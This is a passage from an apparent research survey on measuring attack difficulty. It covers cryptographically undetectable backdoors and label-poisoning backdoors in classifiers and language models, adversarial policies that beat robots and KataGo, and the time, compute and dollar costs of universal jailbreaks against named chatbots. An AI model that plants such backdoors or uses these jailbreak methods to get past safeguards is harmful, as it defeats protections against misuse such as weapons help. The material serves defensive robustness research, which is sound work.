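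The simplest construction works for any classifier. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Without the signing key, no efficient search can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with the program's full description. Seeing other backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one. However, an inspector who reads the network might notice the signature checker.

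A different construction hides the backdoor from inspectors too. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer computes cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input, and training adjusts only the next layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. With these weights, adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and so changes the classifier's answer. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish this network from one trained honestly, even with access to all the weights and training data.

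This limits what certificates can achieve. If an honest training method of this kind produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an efficient program could certify them, that program would have to reject the backdoored versions, in which every input has a nearby adversarial example. It could then tell honest classifiers from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues expect similar backdoors to be possible much more widely, but their proofs of complete undetectability cover only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, not deep networks whose weights all change during training.

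Randomised smoothing avoids this obstacle because it replaces the suspect classifier instead of evaluating it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of the input removes the effect of any backdoor that relies on input changes much smaller than the noise. But a company that knows how much noise the bank will add can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

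The planter also needs the right kind of access. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of some examples. The training procedure must learn from those labels which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The result assumes that the defender can get representative examples of triggers, which is often difficult. It also doesn't cover attackers who control the random numbers or write the weights directly, as the company in Goldwasser's example could.

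How hard an attack is therefore depends on both the policy and what the attacker knows, as in the invented example where a saboteur had planted the policy's failure. Goldwasser's constructions show that the difference in difficulty between attackers can be as large as cryptography allows. If the classifier would have no bad inputs without the backdoor, the key holder can fool the backdoored version with one short calculation, while everyone else may need longer than the age of the universe. An auditor without the key could correctly measure how hard the attack is for outsiders and still learn nothing about how hard it is for the company that holds the key.

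Attackers can also learn more after the measurement. In the construction with random cosines, the altered input is the original plus the key. Anyone who sees both versions of a single application can subtract the original from the altered one to get the key, and can then fool the classifier as easily as the company can, even though the classifier's weights haven't changed.

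## Attacking policies that act, with no limit to small changes

Most papers on defences against adversarial examples assume that the attacker is given a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, but could not find a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow them (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). Many of the papers use the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model.

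Gilmer's group proposed describing attackers by the inputs they can really use.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirate crops the video of a boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal to people | Someone banned from a building disguises their face while guards watch |
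| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Resistance to small changes may not help against these attackers. Mądry's MNIST network had resisted attacks well when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, but it got every digit wrong when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background pixels without limit. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and typically needed six tries to cause an error, even though they used no knowledge of the network.

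An attacker can even submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this easier. According to RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10, Mądry's version of adversarial training cuts the average number of images needed from 19 to 8.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, defended small-change games as basic research that may later help with security. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer's group replied that the best defences train directly on the score, and that their success has not carried over to those problems.

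Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about which errors matter. They expected a classifier that is wrong on a larger volume of inputs to be easier to attack. He pointed out that the inputs produced by the fast gradient sign method have zero volume, yet most undefended models fail on them and any attacker can find them. He thought that how easily errors can be found matters more for security. Christiano's definition sets no limit on the size of a change, so the objection to small-change games does not apply to it.

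### Game screens and forced mistakes

Unlike a classifier, a policy that plays a game or controls a robot acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. An attacker therefore gets many chances in one episode and can use early moves to prepare later ones. But the policy may recover from a single bad action, so researchers usually judge an attack by how many games or how much total reward the policy loses.

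In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues still allowed only small changes to the input. They attacked agents that had learned to play four Atari games by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, here the game score. Each agent's input was the last four frames, represented as 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. A game screen has no correct label, so the researchers treated the agent's preferred action as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely.

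Changing each pixel value by 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so saving the altered screen as an image would erase the attack. Attacks that concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, enough to turn 28 of them from black to white, did the most damage. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on a different agent did less damage, especially if that agent had learned by a different algorithm, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games.

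In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) measured how much reward a policy loses for each step an attacker interferes with. Their policies balanced a pole on a moving cart and earned one point per step, up to 500. Behzadan and Hsu trained the attacker to choose when to force the policy to take the action with the worst expected result.

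| Algorithm that trained the policy | Forced steps to destroy nearly all reward | Points lost per forced step | Points lost with at most five forced steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 71 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 64 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 56 | 224 |

Without a limit on forced steps, the pole fell within about 9 to 12 steps. The adversary was choosing most of the actions by then, so we can't learn much about the policies from this. The five-step limit distinguishes them much better. The step counts are upper bounds on the number needed, because a better adversary might need fewer, though Behzadan and Hsu call them a loose lower bound. Behzadan and Hsu also assume that every attempt to force an action succeeds, which leaves out the effort of finding an input that does so.

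### Opponents that make robots fall over

Adam Gleave pointed out in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that someone who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings has much easier ways to break it. In the experiments in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls only another player in the same game. This player can affect what the victim observes by moving its own body, but it must obey the simulator's physics and the game's rules.

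The victims were simulated robots that a team at OpenAI had trained by self-play, in which policies improve by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. Their training took 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave's group froze each victim, which made it a predictable part of the environment, and trained an opponent to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the opponent took 20 million time steps, at most 3% of the number used to train the victim, and ran in about eight hours on four processor cores.

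In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then blindfolded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value. The blindfolded runner lost to the normal blocker 78% of the time but beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

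The attack did less well in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, which worked very well against one humanoid victim but less well than normal play against two others. Four-legged robots were even harder to beat. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of joint positions the adversary could use to confuse its victim. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that four-legged robots are also more stable, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

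Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to around 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they got a new adversary that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner up.

These robots were far below human ability, which might be the only reason they were vulnerable. In the interview, Gleave expected similar attacks to work on much stronger neural networks, but thought they would be much harder to carry out against a program that looks ahead to the consequences of a stupid move.

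### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, looks ahead in this way. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these estimates to explore continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, the adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights.

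Their first adversary faced KataGo with the search switched off, which left it about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary took 20.4 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, which Wang's group estimated at 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It then won 99.9% of games. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

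The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They then trained another adversary with KataGo's search switched on for much of the training. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

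This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to the adversary, which used only 600 visits.

Gleave was right that search makes an attack harder. The ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, more than 100 times as many as the passing adversary, although some of that went into finding a weakness other than passing. The total was still only 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo's training. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but each game took a lot of compute because KataGo had to search before every move.

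Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Skill at Go therefore cannot explain the adversaries' wins over KataGo.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang's group knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness. A policy can therefore play strongly on average and still be easy to attack, even in a game where every opponent is trying to win.

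The GPU-days measure the compute used to discover the attack, but anyone who has read about it can use it with almost no compute. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone.

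### Three defences, all beaten

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer to see whether the older design was causing the weakness.

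The table shows what happened when they trained new adversaries against each version. The adversaries always used 600 visits.

| Version of the Go program | Its visits per move | Adversary's training, share of victim's | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
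| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

All but one of these attacks used some form of the ring. The exception won 91% of games in December 2023. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing.

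The defences did increase the compute that some attacks needed. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even after 1,401 GPU-days. Wang's adversary had reached 94% at that level of search after about 1,200 GPU-days, against a KataGo without this training. But the nine rounds gave no such protection with little search. At 256 visits, the new adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the original program. The defence also weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play, since the original won 66% of games against the retrained version.

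An adversary's training computation, given as a percentage of its victim's, can be a misleading measure of how much computation an attack takes. The original attack took 2,223 GPU-days and the attack on the May 2024 version took 3,671, including the earlier training it built on. The attacker used 65% more computation and won less often, but the percentage fell from 10% to 9% because KataGo's own training had almost doubled. (Wang's figure for the original attack was 14%, which became 10% because Tseng and colleagues estimated that the original KataGo had used more computation.) The 467% for the vision transformer is misleading in the other direction. That program had only 563 GPU-days of training, and most of the adversary's total was the computation used to train Wang's adversary, which the researchers used as a starting point. Adapting it took about 400 more GPU-days.

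Tseng's group also proposed a definition close to Christiano's. A policy's training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an opponent that uses no more computation per move than the policy and beats it at least a stated share of the time. As with other measures of attack difficulty, experiments give only upper bounds. If the opponent has to win only half the games, this robustness can't exceed the computation used to train the policy, since an identical program would win half. An attacker who can copy the policy's weights gets that identical program without any training.

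A Go program that loses to a much better player hasn't misbehaved in any useful sense. Tseng and colleagues therefore added a second standard, under which a program must not lose games through mistakes a human of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. Every program they tested failed this standard, because an amateur could easily have stopped each attack.

They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, if researchers can find a way to generate them with less computation.

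*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) also let attackers and defenders respond to each other, using a simulated humanoid. The attackers could falsify sensor readings and inject motor commands, and the defenders added checks for implausible data. Later attacks kept their false readings just below the thresholds of those checks. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal. With a defence running, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 tests against those 30 attacks. Another 30 tests used attacks that had been harmless without a defence. The robot failed in 16 of them with a defence running, so some defences may have made matters worse.

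### Exploitability

Exploitability is game theorists' standard measure of how badly a player can do against the worst possible opponent. It is the most an opponent can gain by choosing the best response to the player's strategy, compared with perfect play on both sides. Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the opponent gains 0.1 per round on average, and no other reply does better. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

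*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for a set of strategies π, one for each of N players:

e(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here uᵢ is player i's average payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over every strategy πᵢ′ that player i could switch to. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach one, which is one reason to hope that self-play makes programs robust. But KataGo's defeats show that real training can stop far from equilibrium.

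Exploitability measures how much the best opponent gains, while attack difficulty measures how hard it is to find an opponent that gains a lot. The player who favours rock has low exploitability, but anyone who counts their moves can find the best reply. In Go, nobody can calculate perfect play, so every program presumably makes mistakes that a perfect opponent could exploit to win. Two programs could therefore be equally exploitable even if one loses to an opponent trained for 20 GPU-days and the other withstands a million GPU-days of training.

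Calculating exploitability exactly means working through the whole game, which is impossible for Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent to approximate the best response. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 65% of games at 800 visits against a copy of AlphaZero, another Go program trained by self-play. Any such opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability and an upper bound on the compute needed for an attack. For example, Wang and colleagues' attack used 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of games, an average gain of 0.94 out of a possible 1.

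Researchers now use trained opponents as a routine test in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them for fighting games, alongside matches against the games' built-in opponents. *VGC-Bench* (2025) applied the test to competitive Pokémon, where its best agent had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. For each of four versions of the task, the researchers trained an opponent against the strongest agent. After 3 million training steps, each opponent won about 100% of its games. Those steps don't include the earlier training of the agent each opponent started from, which had already learned to imitate human players. Strong human players also learned to beat the best agent after enough games against it.

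## Attack costs measured on language models

Most tests of language models measure how often attacks succeed, but a few measure how much effort a successful attack takes, which is closer to what Christiano wanted to measure. He also proposed one of the first projects to do this, at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A filter that took twice as long to fool

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a filter for a story-writing model and timed contractors as they tried to write injuries that the filter would accept. The filter was given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and was supposed to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. The contractors could enter any text and see the filter's score for it. Some also had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and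 suggested replacements. An attempt succeeded if the score fell below a fixed threshold and the text contained an injury.

The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The adversarial training used about 19,000 texts from earlier attacks.

| Filter | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
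| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Ziegler and colleagues also ran both filters on 100,033 ordinary texts, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Each filter missed two of these, so their failure rates on ordinary text were the same, even though one took longer to attack than the other.

One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and objected that a single doubling was small, especially since the first doubling is probably the easiest. The researchers replied that they had also hoped for more. They blamed the small filter and the limited number of training examples, and thought they had made more progress on attack than on defence. They later wrote that their first announcement had been too positive for such weak results. Ten doublings would turn 13 minutes into more than 200 hours, but the experiment gives no reason to expect later doublings to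 be as easy as the first.

Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to find a failure, which the researchers estimated cost about $8. Finding one by labelling random texts would have cost about $10,000. Most of that saving came from searching deliberately, since contractors needed only 20 minutes even without the tool.

The contractors' successes were often borderline, and more so after the adversarial training. Using the same tool, the researchers found that the filter also missed some more blatant injuries. One of them guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final filter. The effort an attack takes therefore depends on how bad an output must be to count as a failure.

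### Ten minutes or seven hours of an expert's time

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test companies' models by acting as attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the time they took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different malicious requests nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. They found one for every system they tested.

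An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons. Breaking those of another leading model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards.

The 40-fold difference arose partly because a weakness in the first model was already publicly known. The expert found and used it, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. Against the second model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The comparison also covers only two models, and AISI found much less progress for some companies and for requests unrelated to biology.

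In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies (2025) reported that AISI needed five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Greater intelligence did not seem to make models more resistant to attack. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

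### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit headed by Adam Gleave, has measured the cost of jailbreaks in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked leading models from four companies in June and July 2026 through the paid interfaces that software developers use. Their software randomly assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most adapted from public sources. An experienced attacker assembled another 500 by hand. None of the candidates changed in response to a model's answers.

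A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Automated graders judged the answers. To save money, the researchers first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half.

| Model | Successes among 1,000 random candidates | Successes among the expert's 500 | Average cost of a success by random search |
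|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, the expert's candidates worked 77% of the time, compared with 6% for the random ones, so an experienced attacker would need to try far fewer.

The averages divide the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5 this total was about $3,700, but an attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop at the first. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time:

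cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N × R

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass a quick test on eight requests, and N is the average number of candidates the attacker tries before one passes the full test. The full test takes 103 attempts, enough to be fairly sure that a candidate meets the 75% standard. R raises the cost if the successful candidates are mostly variations on the same idea.

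Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 10% of candidates pass the quick test, one in 100 candidates is universal, and all successful candidates are different, so R is 1. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and spends $17.50 in total. Without the quick test, the attacker would make 103 attempts per candidate and spend $103.

The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an average cost of $24 for cyberattack requests on Grok 4.5. For an attacker who stops at the first success, the estimate is $206, or $954 without the quick test. This change of method moves cyberattacks from Grok's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four in which it had any jailbreaks. The order of the models was much more stable, with Grok 4.5 the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest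 under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the cost of building it. They may also be too high for the two weaker models, because the automated graders missed 24% of the successes that people identified in a sample. The graders checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so these prices don't measure the cost of getting usable help with a weapon.

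The two models that withstood the attacks were tested against a fixed list. AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks to each model, had broken every system they tested, although those were earlier models. Nasr and colleagues had shown in 2025 that testing against a fixed list can badly overstate a defence's strength.

### Success per message

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports the share of attack attempts that succeed instead of the cost of an attack. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a public contest in November 2026, and that 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

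If every message had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 333 messages to break the first of these models and about nine to break the second. But only 1,179 participants, or 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The estimate of 333 messages is therefore too high for someone who can reuse a working method, and probably much too low for a typical participant. The rate combines the difficulty of finding an attack with how often people repeat it, and it excludes the time they spend thinking between messages.

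### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation attack and defence required. They mainly studied classifiers built from language models, such as spam detectors, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Their strongest attack had full access to the model. It succeeded if adding a short string of text to an input turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

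Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Adversarial training helped models of every size. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's initial training succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The adversarial training used only ten times as much computation as one such attack.

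Howe and colleagues then measured how much more compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding on 2% of inputs as the developer uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, the attacker could offset a doubling of the developer's compute by less than doubling their own. For example, if the compute needed for an attack grew with the square root of the developer's compute, a developer who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. However, this attacker needs that compute again for every input, while the developer does the training only once.

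Larger models did better in this comparison, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large ones might eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. Gleave, who worked on both this paper and the leaderboard, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

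For chatbots, the effect of size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, with at most ten queries per request. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives these counts, in trillions, for two versions of the same model.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
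|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model's gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Uses another AI model to rewrite the request | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Uses ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

An attacker can choose the method that takes the least compute, so the 20-fold increase for the gradient attack gives little protection. Most of that increase also comes from running a larger model. The larger version has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the gradient attack takes about 14 times as much compute, and the attack needed only about 1.4 times as many steps. Howe and colleagues similarly found that attacks on different sizes of model in the same family took similar numbers of steps.

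Attack costs also varied by up to about five times between categories of harmful request within a single model, so an average over all categories can hide one with a low attack cost.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training the models against the attacks. They varied how long the models reasoned and the attacker's resources, measured for example by prompt length or number of tries.

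Some attacks had a clear standard of success, such as making the model answer "42" to an arithmetic question. Their success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, so an attacker needed more effort to get the same result. Longer reasoning often didn't protect the models against requests for help with misconduct. Attackers found wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and even human judges often disagreed about whether it did. Christiano had warned that "behaves badly" is hard to define, and here the vague definition made the attack easier.

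*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models. But if attackers can see the reasoning, more of it consistently makes the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. The developer has to pay for the extra reasoning on every request, including harmless ones, unless the model can tell which requests need it.

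### When AI does the attacking

The human time an attack takes depends on the attacker's software. A software tool cut the time Ziegler's contractors needed from 20 minutes to 13 on the same filter. AI agents can do much more of the work than that tool did.

*AutoAdvExBench* gave agents the code for 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers. An agent succeeded if it cut a classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Attacking each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the agent's language model. The cheapest agent broke 13% of the defences, so it spent about $4 for each one it broke. Experts have often spent far more than that on breaking a single defence, but the $4 figure covers only defences that were easy enough for the agent to break, and spending another $4 might not break any of the others.

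*AutoAdvExBench* reported in its first version, from March 2025, that the best agent broke 21% of these defences. The later conference version reports 30% for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, and 37% for several agents combined. In *Claudini*, a 2026 conference paper by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, an AI agent developed new attack algorithms that succeeded up to 40% of the time against a safety model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods.

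AISI's seven-hour figure therefore measures how long the attack took a person using 2025 software. Once an agent can do the searching, breaking the same safeguards could take an expert a few minutes of supervision, even if nobody changes the model.

### One chatbot, several measures

In an invented example, four experts, each paid $150 an hour, spend seven hours apiece attacking the same chatbot. Each sends 400 messages at 5 cents a message, and one finds a universal jailbreak. An AI agent repeats the search from scratch, using half an hour of a person's time and 20,000 messages, each costing 5 cents for the chatbot and 5 cents for the agent. An amateur copies the expert's jailbreak from a website, using five minutes and one message. The table values the amateur's time at the expert's rate.

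| Attacker | Human hours | Messages | Successes per message | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts | 28 | 1,600 | 0.06% | $4,280 |
| AI agent | 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.005% | $2,075 |
| Amateur with a copy | 0.08 | 1 | 100% | $13 |

Measured in human hours, the same chatbot is 56 times easier for the agent to break than for the experts. It is about twice as easy in dollars, but appears more than 12 times harder when measured by successes per message. A company could therefore report only the most favorable figure and still be truthful.

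If the company reported only the successful expert's time, the figure would be seven hours, a quarter of the four experts' total. But an attacker who knew in advance which expert would succeed could hire just that one. The average is the right figure for someone who has to hire attackers without knowing how good they are, and the best attacker's cost is right for a model that skilled people want to break.

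As the amateur's $13 shows, finding an attack and reusing it need separate cost figures. A universal jailbreak is expensive to find but can work on thousands of requests, so its cost per harmful answer may be a few cents. Ziegler's 13 minutes is an average for contractors who found many failures and could learn a filter's weaknesses as they went, so the first failure may have taken longer.

A jailbreak stays easy to reuse until the company fixes the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. The company can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

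### Searches that end without a success

When attackers run out of time or money before succeeding, we know only that a success would have taken more than they spent. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Suppose five experts attack a model for up to 10 hours each. One succeeds after two hours, one after four, and the other three reach the limit without succeeding. Dividing the total of 36 hours by the two successes gives 18 hours per success. If the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, this is a better estimate than the three-hour average of the successful attacks, which leaves out the 30 hours of failed attempts. Ziegler and colleagues also divided total time by the number of successes to calculate their minutes per success.

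Ehghaghi and colleagues instead record an attack's cost as infinite if the attack doesn't reach a 50% success rate within ten queries. By that rule, the gradient attack has an infinite cost on Qwen3-4B, but a cost of only 189 trillion operations on a version of the model with extra safety training. The attack succeeded on 36% of requests against the first model and 67% against the second. The safety training did make the model easier to attack by this method, but the rule exaggerates the difference. The training raised the cost of the other two attacks.

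FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 is also censored. Timm and colleagues used the 3/p rule for random testing to calculate a minimum of $14,200. They give the same minimum for every combination of model and domain in which they found no jailbreak, including biological weapons on Grok 4.5, so it can't be used to tell which of those is hardest to break.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That is too strong, because their calculation puts a lower bound only on the average cost of a random search. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much.

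### Rewards and market prices

Stuart Schechter, a computer security researcher, proposed in 2002 using a market to measure how hard software is to break. A company would offer a reward for a new vulnerability and raise the amount until someone claimed it. The final reward would indicate what the vulnerability cost to find. Nobody has to choose whether to measure effort in hours, queries or computation, because the people competing for the reward will use whichever combination is cheapest for them. If AI agents make attacks cheaper, the price should fall without anyone redesigning the test.

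Companies already offer rewards for jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype filter. The jailbreak had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours of work, 183 people found none. If the chance of success was the same in every hour, we can be 95% confident that people like these would need at least 1,000 hours of work per success on average.

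In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest on an improved version. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, much less than security experts usually earn. Many participants must have had other reasons to take part, such as curiosity or reputation, so hiring people to do the same work would cost more than the prize money.

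A reward can also be higher than the cost of an attack. A seller may know of a criminal buyer who would pay more, or may demand extra for the legal risk. If several people are searching and only the first gets paid, the reward has to cover the chance of working for nothing. An unclaimed reward is even harder to interpret, because the people who could win it may not have heard of it or may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. FAR.AI's dollar figures avoid these problems because they count only the cost of a search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that the figures are not market prices.

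A market price also depends on what a successful attack is worth. In October 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents in a simulation on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. GPT-5 searched 2,849 contracts with no known weaknesses at a cost of $3,476 and found ways to take $3,694. The profit would have been $218, so a small rise in search costs would have eliminated it. A lack of profit won't deter someone who wants a jailbreak to help build a weapon and doesn't expect to earn anything from it.

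## Security amplification, the use the measure was proposed for

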